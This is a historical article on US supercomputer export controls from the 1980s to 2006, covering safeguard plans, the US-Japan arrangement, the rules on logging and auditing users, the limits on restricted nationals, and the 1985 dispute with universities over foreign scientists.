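# Supercomputer export safeguard plans and controls on foreign users in the 1980s and 1990s

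## Why the United States licensed supercomputers and worried about who used them

From the mid-1980s the United States controlled the export of supercomputers, the fastest computers of their time, and, for many buyers, their use. An American company needed an export licence from the Commerce Department for each sale abroad. The department often required the end user, the organisation that would run the machine, to sign a safeguard plan. By signing, the end user agreed to inspection and to limits on who could run programs on the computer, for what purposes and from where. Official texts after 1995 call the same machines "high-performance computers". The controls were still in force in 2006, when ordinary desktop computers were much faster than the machines officials had first controlled.

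### The machines and their military uses

*Supercomputers Government Plans and Policies* (1986), an Office of Technology Assessment background paper for Congress, defines supercomputers as the class of the most powerful computers available at any particular time. A model could therefore stop counting as a supercomputer simply because faster ones came out.

FCCSET's *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers* (1983), the report of a panel of federal agencies, found that two American companies, Cray Research and Control Data, were the only makers of the current generation of supercomputers and had sold about 70 machines in six countries. The panel put the peak speed of the Cray-1, then the most common model, at about 100 million floating-point operations a second. (A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of the many-digit numbers used in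 scientific work.) Each machine cost more than $10 million, and fewer than 150 existed worldwide, according to Sanger's New York Times report *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985).

The US government was by far the largest customer for supercomputers, and it used a good part of what it bought for weapons work. *Supercomputers* (1983), an Intelligence Community Staff briefing for the Director of Central Intelligence, includes a partial inventory of machines delivered or on order. Of the 42 it lists in the United States, 11 were for weapons research and 3 were for military and intelligence work. Most of the others were for weather forecasting, aerodynamics, reactor research and industry.

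These users all needed to run simulations. A program that simulates a storm, or the air around a wing, divides space into cells and computes what happens in each cell from one instant to the next. Smaller cells make the results more accurate but require much more computation. A National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration memorandum filed with the same briefing said that doubling the resolution in all three dimensions generally takes sixteen times as much computation, because there are eight times as many cells and about twice as many time steps. A computer sixteen times slower would therefore have to run sixteen times as long or simulate at half the resolution.

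Nuclear weapon design was the oldest use of this kind. The first program run on the ENIAC, an American electronic computer of the 1940s, was a weapons calculation for Los Alamos, and in 1983 the Energy Department still said that each new generation of computers made its weapon designers less dependent on experiments. However, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress, that the first atomic weapons were designed with slide rules, and that simulating an explosion takes closely guarded data from real tests as well as computing power. In their view, supercomputers were most useful to a country that had already tested nuclear weapons, because it could then refine its warheads with fewer tests and hide its progress.

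The Intelligence Community Staff also listed codebreaking and anti-submarine warfare as uses for supercomputers, which both involve picking out a faint signal from a lot of noise. The Office of Technology Assessment added designing weapon systems and calculating the ballistic trajectories of missiles. By 1985 the State Department was also citing the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

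These lists describe what Americans did with supercomputers, but the government had worked out surprisingly little about whether a particular adversary could do the same. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the executive branch had still identified how specific countries might use such computers, and at what performance levels, only for nuclear weapons. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, summarized the logic of the policy in three premises: some problems of great importance to national security need these machines, some countries of concern have the scientists and armed forces to use the answers, and the machines have features that make control possible in practice. They thought a strong case could be made that all three held during the Cold War.

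### Licences, agencies and CoCom

The United States licensed supercomputer exports under the Export Administration Act of 1979, which gave the Commerce Department authority over civilian products with military applications, known as "dual-use" goods. According to the Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports*, the act's national security purpose was to preserve American "lead time" by slowing, if not stopping, the flow of technology to the Soviet bloc.

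Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed the Commerce Department's explicit approval, and the decision depended heavily on the politics of the time. Goodman and colleagues recall that under President Ford, Control Data could sell several large Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries. Presidents Carter and Reagan cancelled a number of high-end sales after the invasion of Afghanistan and in response to Soviet human rights policies. When personal computers arrived, factories around the world made millions of them and sold them through too many dealers for anyone to track. In January 1985, the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first group of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT. From then on, policy treated mass-market computers differently from the few very large machines.

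Commerce shared responsibility for export controls with other agencies. According to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the American system, Commerce had the main say over dual-use goods and the State Department over arms, while the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency dealt with nuclear proliferation. The Defense Department had its own office for regulating exports of strategic technology. In Japan, one trade ministry handled the whole task with a twentieth of the staff. The difference affected American computer makers, since Western Europe made up 40 per cent of their supercomputer market. FCCSET asked Commerce and Defense to look for ways to speed up licensing.

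American export licensing was of little use if a buyer could get the same goods from an ally, so in 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describe it as a voluntary organisation based on an informal agreement, with Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland as members. The members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods, and could block one another's exports. CoCom's controls targeted the Warsaw Pact countries and China, and did not cover sales to India or Israel.

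### Time-sharing

For large computers, the system seems to have worked. Goodman and colleagues found few examples of a country of concern covertly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer during the Cold War, though their count would miss the best-hidden cases. But keeping supercomputers out of a country did not stop its scientists from using ones located elsewhere.

The United States worried about who used supercomputers because of time-sharing. A supercomputer cost too much to serve one person, so its owner divided its hours among many. Users submitted programs from terminals, and the computer ran them in turn and returned the results. A terminal could be down the corridor or, over a telephone line or a network, in another city. In 1983 the Energy Department was already offering scientists at its laboratories and at universities 800 hours a year on a Cray-1 through the network that served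 its fusion programme. Some owners sold time commercially. A Soviet or Chinese physicist on a research visit could run programs on a machine that no American company could lawfully have shipped to Moscow or Beijing.

It is hard to say how much of this went on. The fullest official account is in the U.S. State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers, since declassified, that officials prepared for an interagency group on technology transfer. According to the papers, scientists from countries on CoCom's list had received "hundreds of hours" on American supercomputers because no policy prevented it. Sanger reported that these machines could solve in a day problems that took the largest conventional computers months or years. If so, 300 hours, or about twelve days, could replace a year or more of work on the best computer a Soviet institute was likely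 to have. The papers give the hours as fact, but on their military value report only that "some contend" the time was enough for significant work.

The same papers give three aims for the controls. The first two were to keep supercomputers out of the listed countries and to keep those countries' citizens away from the technology for making them. The third was to stop those citizens from using Western machines to learn how they worked, or to do military or intelligence work that a lesser computer could not handle. Officials broadly agreed that monitoring might achieve this third aim, because a foreign visitor was unlikely to risk running a weapons program if he had reason to think that someone would look at it. Without monitoring he might take the chance, at least for a calculation that he could do nowhere else. Much of the later system of safeguard plans follows from this reasoning, which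 relies on deterrence and does not require anyone to catch every misuse.

It also made every exported machine a concern, even when the buyer was friendly. In August 1985 the State Department counted 109 supercomputers of American origin, excluding the Defense Department's own. Of these, 65 were in the United States and 44 were abroad, and a visiting scientist might get time on any of the machines abroad.

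### The arrangement with Japan

The United States could attach conditions to those machines only as long as buyers had no other supplier, and foreign laboratories would soon be able to buy faster ones from Japan. In February 1982 computer scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories toured Japanese manufacturers to assess their progress. They also told the companies about the Energy Department's need for more powerful machines, according to the journal article *Japanese supercomputer technology*. A year later Hitachi, Fujitsu and Nippon Electric were all entering the field, and Nippon Electric was promising a computer for 1985 with a peak of 1,300 million operations a second, thirteen times that of the Cray-1.

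In March 1984 the interagency group decided to seek an agreement with Japan, and the two governments reached one that year. Each would attach to its foreign sales a clause denying access to nationals of the countries on CoCom's list, including China. The clause applied to every supercomputer exported, so even buyers in allied countries had to accept it. The two governments also coordinated their exports of particular machines. Goodman and colleagues describe a list of the ten or so most powerful models, to which the governments added any new computer that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations a second.

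Japan also applied the rule at home, and by August 1985 it had refused about three dozen visas because of it. But the United States had no rule for supercomputers on its own soil. When the subject came up, its negotiators replied that the matter was under review and that they expected to act soon. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of technology exports, told Sanger that a country that refuses to sell the machines but lets the same people use them within its borders has lost the whole battle.

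Neither government publicized the arrangement. In its papers, the State Department told readers to treat even the arrangement's existence as classified, and the Commerce Department issued no written regulations. Commerce told manufacturers informally, for each sale, whether their product counted as a supercomputer and which safeguards the buyer must accept. A published rule was probably unnecessary, since there were only a few manufacturers and about ten models. But the companies came to dislike the secrecy. They could not tell why one licence was approved and another was not, and they suspected that their Japanese competitors were getting easier treatment. In 1988 Congress required Commerce to publish a definition of a supercomputer, and the first proposal appeared that December.

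By late 1990 the arrangement needed revising. Relations with the Soviet Union were improving, several European firms that had made no commitments on exports seemed ready to build supercomputers, and the list of named models went out of date as manufacturers released new ones. American and Japanese officials renegotiated between March and June 1991. They replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and eased the requirements for sales to Western allies. For countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, the two governments would consult before each export, and each had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. This partly addressed the manufacturers' complaint, since American officials could now see which exports their Japanese counterparts were about to approve.

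The stated purpose had shifted as well. The papers of 1985 are about communist countries and their citizens. In *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, the White House announcement of the new terms, Fitzwater (1991) spoke of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, and his example of a sensitive buyer was a country that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later writers tend to read this purpose back into 1984. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the original agreement as a non-proliferation measure, and so does the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, an advocacy group's protest against loosening it. Both aims may have been present from the start, since the agreement covered sales to non-communist countries. But the papers closest to the negotiation attribute the agreement to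 fear that Soviet-bloc and Chinese scientists would use machines in third countries, which seems to better explain why the first safeguards dealt so much with users.

### Outline of events, 1984 to 2006

Most of these dates come from Goodman and colleagues for the years to 1995 and from McLoughlin and Fergusson for the later ones.

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1984 | The United States and Japan agree to control supercomputer exports jointly. |
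| 1985 | The Commerce Department frees the first personal computers from control. US agencies debate whether to bar some foreign scientists from supercomputers inside the country. |
| 1988 | Congress requires a published definition of a supercomputer. |
| 1991 | The United States and Japan revise their arrangement and adopt the 195 MTOPS threshold. |
| 1992 | The Commerce Department publishes the definition and the safeguard requirements. |
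| 1994 | The threshold rises to 1,500 MTOPS in February. CoCom ends in March. |
| 1996 | The Commerce Department sorts countries into four computer tiers, each with its own licensing policy. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser and voluntary successor to CoCom, takes shape in July. |
| 1997 | Congress requires advance notice of many computer exports to third-tier countries, among them China, India and Russia, and checks after delivery. |
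| 1999 | A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox publishes its findings on American computers in China. |
| 2000–2002 | Presidents Clinton and Bush raise the thresholds several times. The licensing threshold for third-tier countries reaches 190,000 MTOPS in March 2002. |
| 2005 | The Wassenaar members approve a new measure of computer performance to replace MTOPS. |
| 2006 | In January the United States has yet to write the new measure into its own regulations. |

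## What the regulations required of a supercomputer's owner and users

Before 1992 the Commerce Department set the terms of safeguard plans informally, so buyers could not look them up. Goodman and colleagues mention round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded the computer's activity for later review, and limits on who could get near the machine.

When Commerce began writing public rules, it considered basing the safeguards partly on a computer's speed. Its January 1990 proposal set thresholds of 100, 150 and 300 million floating-point operations a second for different levels of safeguards. The final rules, published on 18 May 1992, had a single threshold, and the buyer's country determined which of five safeguard levels applied.

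### The five levels of 1992

The five levels in the table come from a summary by Goodman and colleagues. The countries come from the Bureau of Export Administration (1995), the part of the Commerce Department that issued the licences. The bureau named them in May 1995, when it proposed a rewrite of its regulations.

| Buyer's country | What Commerce asked for |
| --- | --- |
| Japan, as the other supplier, and by 1995 also Canada | No licence |
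| Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, the United Kingdom | A licence with three minimum conditions, but no safeguard plan |
| Austria, Finland, Iceland, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Venezuela | A short safeguard plan ("Level 1"), which the buyer's government also had to certify if the computer reached 1,950 MTOPS |
| Bahrain, the Czech Republic, Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Poland, Qatar, Slovakia, Taiwan, Yemen, and countries on a separate nuclear control list | A long safeguard plan ("Level 2"), which the buyer's government always had to certify |
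| Restricted countries such as Iran | Every safeguard, though Commerce would generally refuse the licence |

Few requirements applied in the close allied countries in the second row. The exporter had to protect the computer from theft during shipment. Without Commerce's written permission, nobody could resell or move the computer, and the owner could not let restricted nationals use it. A British university that accepted these terms could otherwise run any program and connect the computer to anything, unless Commerce had added conditions to the licence.

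Level 1 added duties but mostly let the owner choose how to meet them. A Swedish or South Korean buyer had to guard against theft and unauthorized use, give each user a password or an ID, monitor what people did with the computer, and report suspicious requests to its own government. The buyer also had to promise not to use the machine for nuclear explosives, missiles that could carry them, or chemical or biological weapons. Before approving such a sale, officials considered how well the buyer's government cooperated on export controls and whether the buyer worked on codes, anti-submarine warfare or strategic defence.

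The Level 2 plan also prescribed the methods, including who could hold the spare parts. A ban on restricted nationals applied at every level that involved a licence, and it was the only rule about users for the closest allies. This fits the origin of the controls in 1984, when the United States and Japan were worried about visiting scientists in third countries.

### A menu of thirty-six conditions

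In January 1996 Commerce replaced the five levels with four tiers of countries, each with its own licensing rules, but it kept the long safeguard plan. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists 36 numbered safeguard conditions, copied almost word for word from the Level 2 list. It also repeats an error in the paragraph on universities, where the cross-reference to the committee that approves users has the wrong number.

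After several agencies had reviewed an application, the bureau told the exporter which of the listed conditions it would require for that sale. The exporter then obtained a plan in which the end user agreed to those conditions. Officials might choose five conditions or thirty, and the rule contains no formula for choosing. A buyer could therefore face any of the conditions described below, but few buyers may have faced all of them. The text of the rule also does not show how officials applied it, or whether the guards and committees did what the plan required.

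### Guards, passwords and the manufacturer's staff

Some of the conditions would suit any valuable machine. The exporter had to send the computer under escort or monitoring, by the most secure route possible. The exporter could not use the services of any country in the fourth tier, the states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The end user had to keep the computer in one secure building with security staff on duty around the clock. Only the minimum number of people needed to run the computer could go near it, use the operators' consoles or enter the sensitive storage areas. The owner could use it only for the activities on the licence, and the exporter could supply only software for those activities.

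Besides watching the door, the security staff opened accounts and assigned passwords, which they had to change frequently and at unpredictable intervals. They could refuse a password to anyone. They decided whether each user was acceptable under the licence, took random samples of data and read the logs every day. If a program looked wrong, they could stop it mid-run and examine its output. Guards are not usually trained to do this, so a centre that accepted the full list of duties would have needed people who could read scientific programs.

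The end user hired the security staff, but the manufacturer supervised them. The manufacturer's representatives performed all maintenance and had to be at the site or readily available. They had to be present when the security staff opened accounts, assigned passwords, sampled data or approved programs. Commerce could also require the manufacturer to provide people to help run the centre for a fixed period, or to keep its own electronic connection to the computer, through which it could inspect work in progress and audit every job.

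Only the manufacturer's representatives could change the password system, and only they could see or change the source code of the operating system, the program that controls everything else on the computer. By restricting the source code, Commerce fairly clearly meant to keep the owner from falsifying the logs. The operating system wrote them, so anyone who could alter it could remove a forbidden job from the record, and the owner had the best opportunity to do so.

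The manufacturer also controlled the spare parts. It could keep only the minimum number at the site, in an area that nobody else could enter, and it had to account for each one. This gave the United States leverage over a foreign owner it could not easily take to court, because only the manufacturer was allowed to repair the machine, which would eventually stop working without parts. If the exporter reported a violation, Commerce could suspend or end the licence, stop parts that had not yet left the United States, and refuse licences for more.

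Much of this depended on a company policing its own customer, to whom it may have hoped to sell the next model. The rule required the company to report any information about possible violations immediately, and its future licences depended on Commerce's goodwill, but its sales office would still have had mixed feelings about finding a problem.

### Development mode and production mode

The most technical conditions governed how a program gained access to the whole machine. Physical security cannot stop an approved user from running a forbidden calculation, so the regulations divided all work on the computer into development and production. The operating system had to label each job as one or the other and keep track of it.

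In development mode, a user could write a program, change it, compile it (translate it into instructions the computer can execute) and test it. The staff first checked that the intended application matched an approved use. They could inspect the program at any time, and they limited how much of the computer the user could use, so the user could not run the program at full size.

In production mode the user could use all of the computer's resources but could no longer change the program, or use any tool that could change it. Before a program entered this mode, the security staff and the manufacturer's representatives had to certify that it did what the licence allowed. Software and physical locks then protected the certified version. The security staff had to approve any correction, even to one line, with a representative of the manufacturer present.

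The rule let scientists experiment freely with small portions of a supercomputer, but a program could use the machine's full power only after someone had read and locked it. This division makes sense because officials worried about large calculations. A weapon designer gains little from a small portion of a supercomputer, since a lesser machine would do as well, but he could not get the full power elsewhere. The rule burdened honest users because scientific programs change constantly and each correction needed another approval. Often the first full-size run exposed an error that the small tests had missed.

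The operating system also had to record how each production job executed, so that auditors could build a statistical profile of the program. The rule does not list what to record. Processor time, memory and the amount of data read and written would be natural choices, since a weather model and a codebreaking program use them in very different proportions. An auditor could then compare the profile with the program's stated purpose or its earlier runs, and look more closely at any mismatch.

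### Logs, limits and audits

The computer had to log all use and keep a separate log of security events. The usage log had to show at least who used the computer, the dates and times, and how much system time they used. Another log recorded who had permission to use it, and for which project and purpose. The end user had to keep the daily logs for at least a year. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that each log would take five minutes and each monthly report thirty. Those figures cover only the paperwork, and the salaries of the security staff would have been a far larger expense.

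A licence could also set a monthly limit on processor time, and the owner had to write to Commerce before approving a request that exceeded it. Such a limit is crude, but it works even when nobody understands the program, because it restricts the size of the calculations users can finish.

Each university also had to set up a peer review group, because its computer served many departments and no single official could judge all the work. The group included an expert from every department or field that the licence covered. It read all requests, recommended which projects and users to accept, and set limits on the computer resources for each project. Afterwards it checked the results against those limits, and each month it sent the security staff a description of any runs that had exceeded them. Physicists would presumably notice an odd request from another physicist sooner than a guard would,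 but they might also be reluctant to report a colleague.

The group sent its recommendations to the security staff and to a technical committee of experts from the buyer's country and the exporting company. This committee, which included at least one employee of the exporter, approved all accounts and kept the list of users. A steering committee made up of nationals of the buyer's country oversaw the centre's management.

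Every quarter, an independent consultant audited the use of the computer and the safeguards. Both governments had to approve the consultant, and the end user paid the fee. American officials or employees of the exporter could also inspect the site at least once a year, on short notice. They could read source code, machine code, and a program's input and output data, both on the computer that day and in samples that the staff had stored earlier. The stored samples were important because a user who expected a visit could delete a file from the computer but had no access to the archive.

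The obligations could end while the computer was still in use. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the rule that raised the threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, released exporters and foreign buyers from licence conditions once the same item could go to them without an individual licence. For example, a buyer in an eligible country who had signed a plan in 1993 for a 900-MTOPS computer would no longer have had to keep the logs or admit the auditors from 24 February 1994. Limits on re-export remained, and Commerce could still punish earlier violations. Each increase in the threshold could therefore end the supervision of computers already abroad, as well as freeing new sales.

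### Remote users

Remote users, who ran programs on the computer from another site, were a problem for the people who wrote the safeguards because most of the protections depended on a guarded building. A guard could see who was using a terminal inside the building, but not who was connecting by telephone line.

The 1996 list therefore began from a refusal. Without Commerce's permission, the owner could not connect the computer to any other computer outside the centre, and could generally not place terminals outside the centre either. If the licence did allow an outside terminal, several conditions followed:

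- The room with the terminal needed physical security equal to that of the computer centre.
- The terminal could draw on only a minimal share of processor time, memory and other resources.
- It had to use a dedicated line, one that carried no other traffic, and a network access controller, a device that decides which connections to let through.
- The security staff had to check the password and identity of the user before each session could begin.

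Data from outside had to go first to a separate processor or the network controller, so that the staff could examine it before it entered the computer. Terminals in the same compound as the centre could send their input directly.

These terms suited a time when an outside connection was a special installation that an engineer set up and a guard could watch. By 1996 scientists were used to reaching computers over shared networks, and a dedicated line with a guarded room at the far end would have seemed odd. A university with several campuses, or a weather service with regional offices, might have had to choose between requesting many permissions and making its staff travel.

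Later plans focused less on the line and more on what the remote user could do, especially whether the user had "computational access". *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (the agency's name since 2002), defines this as the ability to create, load or execute a program, including any powers of system administration. Retrieving stored data does not count, nor does entering and receiving transactions through an approved program. A forecaster in another city who can only open yesterday's weather map does not have computational access, but one who can send in a new forecasting program does, as does an administrator who can install one for somebody else.

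Under this plan, the owner needed the bureau's permission to offer remote computational access. If the bureau gave it, the owner had to protect the system and keep an audit trail of all users. The owner no longer needed a dedicated line or a guarded terminal room.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which dates from about 2004, every application also had to state whether there would be remote users, where they were, and whether they would have full or limited computational access. If they had full access and could run programs of their choice, Commerce might require an addendum to the safeguard plan for each remote site. Someone at or responsible for the site usually had to sign it. Remote users in a large corporation who could run only certain business or financial applications needed no separate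 papers, and one signature from the parent company or the system administrator covered them all.

An end user could promise that its own staff would follow the rules, but it had limited power over an institute in another city. The earlier rules had handled this problem only with locks and cables. The addendum solved it by having the people at the remote site make the promise themselves.

### Restricted nationals

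Without prior written permission from the Commerce Department, the owner could not give citizens of certain countries physical or computational access to the supercomputer. The owner also could not issue them a password or an ID, do any work on the computer on their behalf, or establish "conscious or direct ties" to networks they operated, including the networks' subscribers.

Without the ban on work on their behalf, a visiting scientist with no password could have given a program to a colleague and collected the results the next day. But it is hard to say how far the ban reached when scientists worked together. If a Swedish chemist ran a calculation for a paper with an Iranian co-author, the work was arguably for both of them. The wording on networks was less strict. An owner who connected the computer to a large network could not know everyone on it, and the words "conscious or direct"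 seem to excuse a link that the owner neither knew of nor arranged.

The rule depended on citizenship, regardless of a person's employer or place of residence. It covered an Iranian doctoral student who had lived in Vienna for ten years, but an Austrian who worked for an Iranian company could have an account as long as the work was not on behalf of Iranians.

The list of restricted nationalities changed almost completely. Under the 1984 arrangement with Japan, restricted nationals were citizens of the communist countries on CoCom's list, including China. The 1996 rule named the seven countries of the fourth tier: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Russia and China were now in the third tier, whose civilian buyers could get fairly powerful American computers without an individual licence. The old clause would have kept a Soviet physicist off a German supercomputer in 1985,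 but in 1996 the same physicist, now a Russian, could use one without breaking any rule about nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's later plan lists only six countries, omitting Iraq, and a stray comma in the published text probably marks where Iraq was removed.

In 1996 the ban on access by restricted nationals also began to apply to buyers who had signed nothing. Commerce let exporters ship computers above 2,000 MTOPS to Western Europe, Japan and other first-tier countries under a general licence, a standing permission that required no application. It still prohibited access by citizens of the seven countries. A French laboratory, for example, did not need a safeguard plan, inspections or reports, but it could not give an account to a Syrian. It is unclear how anyone would have discovered a breach, because the licence gave nobody the right to inspect the laboratory's logs.

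### Banks and the buyer's government

Banks and airlines also bought very fast computers, and a strict ban on use by restricted nationals would have been awkward for them, since even a Cuban withdrawing money from a cash machine makes some use of the bank's computer. In 1996 the Commerce Department offered reduced safeguards to buyers who used the computer only for six kinds of non-scientific business: financial services, insurance, reservations, point-of-sale systems, marketing mailing lists, and retail or wholesale inventory control.

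For these commercial users, the ban on restricted nationals covered only "user-accessible programmability", the ability to program the computer. A Cuban customer could withdraw money from a bank but could not write software for it. The later definition of computational access makes the same distinction and uses banking transactions as its example. A bank's computer can simulate a missile's flight if someone loads the right program, so these lighter terms worked only if the buyer kept its promise to dedicate the machine to business.

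For other buyers, Commerce often also wanted a certificate signed by the buyer's government. Under the 1996 rule, the export control agency of the buyer's country certified that the end user had declared that it would use the computer only for the stated purposes and follow the safeguards. The agency also promised to tell the United States about any evidence of a change, such as a new owner, that could affect the aims of the safeguards. It did not vouch for the truth of the declaration, and this wording did not commit it to inspect anything. But the certificate made the buyer answerable to its own government and gave Washington an agency to complain to. Commerce could ask for further assurances in particular cases.

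By about 2004 Commerce had specified how the certificate was to be obtained and delivered. The end user signed the plan and took it to the government agency. The agency certified it and gave it to an official at the American embassy, usually a commercial or economic officer, who forwarded it to the licensing officer in Washington. The exporter could help to find the right agency and explain the process but was not allowed to handle the document, presumably to prevent the exporter from altering it. Every licensed sale to China also needed an end-user certificate from the Chinese trade ministry, which issued them only for companies that were legal entities under Chinese law.

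### An invented example

In a hypothetical case set in 1996, a university in a third-tier country has bought an American computer, and the Commerce Department has imposed all the relevant conditions from the list. An engineer at a branch campus 30 kilometres away wants to calculate how air flows around the wing of a small passenger aircraft.

The licence must already list civil aerodynamics as an approved use and include a terminal at the branch campus. If either is missing, the university has to write to the Commerce Department and wait for an answer.

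The engineer submits a request with the name and purpose of the project and asks for 20 hours of processor time a month. If this is more than the licence allows, the university again has to ask Commerce. Otherwise the peer review group accepts 20 hours as the project's monthly limit and sends its recommendation to the security staff and the technical committee. The committee, which includes an employee of the manufacturer, approves the account. The security staff check the engineer's nationality. If she were a Libyan citizen, she could not have a password, and her colleagues could not run the program for her.

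She works in a guarded room at the branch campus, on a line that connects only to the computer centre. The security staff confirm her identity at the start of each session. When she sends a file describing the wing's shape, it arrives at a separate processor, where the staff can examine it before it goes any further.

In development mode, a user writes her program and tests it on a coarse grid, which takes one hour. A run with double the resolution in all three dimensions would take about sixteen times as long, so she asks to move to production. The security staff and the manufacturer's representative read the program, certify that it calculates airflow for an approved purpose, and lock it. The rule is vague about how she would then run it, because a production program may use the whole computer but a remote terminal may use only a minimal share. Most likely an operator at the centre would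 start the run for her.

A user's run takes 30 hours instead of 16. The operating system logs the run and records its profile, and the peer review group includes it in the monthly report because it exceeded the limit. At the end of the quarter, the consultant asks the user about the run, and she explains that the calculation converged slowly. Some months later, American inspectors arrive on short notice. They read her source code and look at samples of her data that the staff had set aside.

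A user could still have run a certified program to help design a cruise missile. A program that calculates the airflow around an aircraft wing can do much the same for a missile that flies at a similar speed, if the user supplies a different shape. The program would not have changed, and its statistical profile would have looked normal. Only someone who examined the input or the results could have caught the user, and that person would have had to recognize a missile in a long file of coordinates. Certification was probably better at excluding programs with only one plausible purpose, such as simulating a nuclear explosion, than at controlling the use of programs with many.

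### The standard plan of the 2000s

Over the next few years Commerce came to rely on a much shorter document. The Export Administration Regulations' *Control Policy*, as it stood in 2001, allowed licences to carry safeguard conditions "in certain cases", depending on the country, the end user and the end use. Manufacturers had complained about secret terms in the 1980s, but by the time of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), exporters could find the most common safeguards on a public website, with a link to a sample plan.

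The "standard" plan has 15 provisions. It keeps the ban on unapproved uses and transfers, the requirements for a secure building, passwords and logs, and the right to inspect. It omits most of the requirements that made the 1996 list so demanding.

| | The 1996 list | The standard plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs | Staff certify each program before it runs at full power | Staff inspect programs as necessary and remove any that break the licence terms |
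| Logs | Staff read them daily and keep them for at least one year | Staff read them as far as necessary and keep them for at least two years |
| The manufacturer | Supervises security and performs all maintenance | Receives reports of security breaches and may take part in inquiries after delivery |
| Processor time | The licence may set a monthly amount | No monthly amount |
| Outside audit | Every quarter | None |
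| Inspection on site | On short notice, at least once a year | On short notice, with no set frequency |

Under the plan, the owner also needed permission to upgrade the computer, or combine it with others, in a way that raised its rated performance, a provision the 1996 list lacked. This reflects a change in technology, since by the 2000s a buyer could build a faster machine by joining several slower ones. Under the guidance, exporters were to state the performance of the final system, including any of the customer's older equipment.

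Commerce used the standard plan for about 90 per cent of its licences for third-tier countries. To save time, it encouraged exporters to have the customer sign the plan before the review ended. For most commercial sales the customer's own signature was enough, but a government certificate was likely to be required for a military or university buyer in the third tier, and for any computer with particularly high performance. The agencies could add conditions if a buyer or a computer seemed riskier than usual. They examined military users, research institutions and universities more closely, especially those with remote users who had full computational access.

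The hypothetical engineer would have had an easier time under these terms. The exporter would have declared the branch campus in its application, someone there would probably have signed an addendum, and the university's government would probably have certified the plan. If Commerce had approved her remote access, she could then have logged on over an ordinary network and changed her program as often as she liked. The university would have kept a log of her work for two years. Its own security staff would have decided whether to look at the program, since no manufacturer's representative or quarterly consultant would have been there to ask about it.

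The 1996 list was meant to stop forbidden calculations before they started. The standard plan relied mainly on records and the chance that an inspector would read them, which was closer to the system's original reasoning that users would follow the rules because someone might check. This approach costs less and interferes less with research, but it deters misuse only if inspections actually happen.

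### The move in 2006

On 24 April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced MTOPS with a new measure of speed. It also deleted the supplement to the regulations containing the safeguard requirements, and added a short paragraph to the instructions for licence applications in another part. The regulations still required a plan, but the content of the plan was now in a sample on the agency's website.

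The standard plan still offers banks and similar firms lighter terms on restricted nationals, but for the definition of such firms it refers to the supplement that the rule deleted. Practice otherwise seems to have changed little. In a later edition of its guidance, which used the new unit in its examples, the Bureau of Industry and Security still put the share of standard plans at about 90 per cent.

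Under the Export Administration Regulations' *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, anyone applying for a licence to send a high-performance computer to a third-tier country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, must include a safeguard plan signed by the end user. The same applies to parts that would upgrade a computer already there. These requirements were still in force in August 2026.

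## The 1985 dispute over foreign scientists on American supercomputers

In 1985 American officials tried to bar citizens of communist countries from using supercomputers in the United States, as they were already asking foreign buyers to do abroad. This was harder at home because the Commerce Department could attach conditions to an export licence, but an American owner needed no licence. The government could act only through visas, the machines it owned and the research money it gave out.

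### The clause in the university contracts

The public dispute began over federal money for supercomputer centres. Early in 1985 the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, offered $200 million towards centres at Cornell, Princeton, the University of Illinois and the University of California at San Diego. The centres would do no classified work, but the draft contracts required them to turn away citizens of the Soviet bloc, China and other countries under export controls.

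Nobody had asked this of American scientists before. *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, a September 1985 article in the American Institute of Physics magazine Physics Today, reported that at least 17 supercomputers in the United States were already open to academics and that none excluded foreigners. An Eastern European scientist was using a Cray-1 in Colorado that summer to study comets.

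Accounts differ on where the clause came from. Physics Today reported that the foundation knew other agencies were drafting a national policy and decided on its own to write limits into its agreements. Foundation officials told Sanger that the Defense Department had suggested wording. Both accounts may be true, if the foundation wanted a clause and the Defense Department supplied the text.

Cornell, Princeton and Illinois refused to sign. Allen Sinisgalli, who negotiated for the twelve universities behind the Princeton centre, said that foreign scholars were in the country for legitimate purposes and that the clause would deny their rights. Only San Diego, where the private company that was to operate the centre had handled the negotiations, accepted the Pentagon's wording.

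The foundation then backed down and, in place of the ban, asked each centre to promise to follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego and the Princeton consortium agreed, though the consortium kept the option of withdrawing if the policy infringed academic freedom. Cornell and Illinois objected even to the promise, and the foundation dropped it for them after an exchange of letters and visits.

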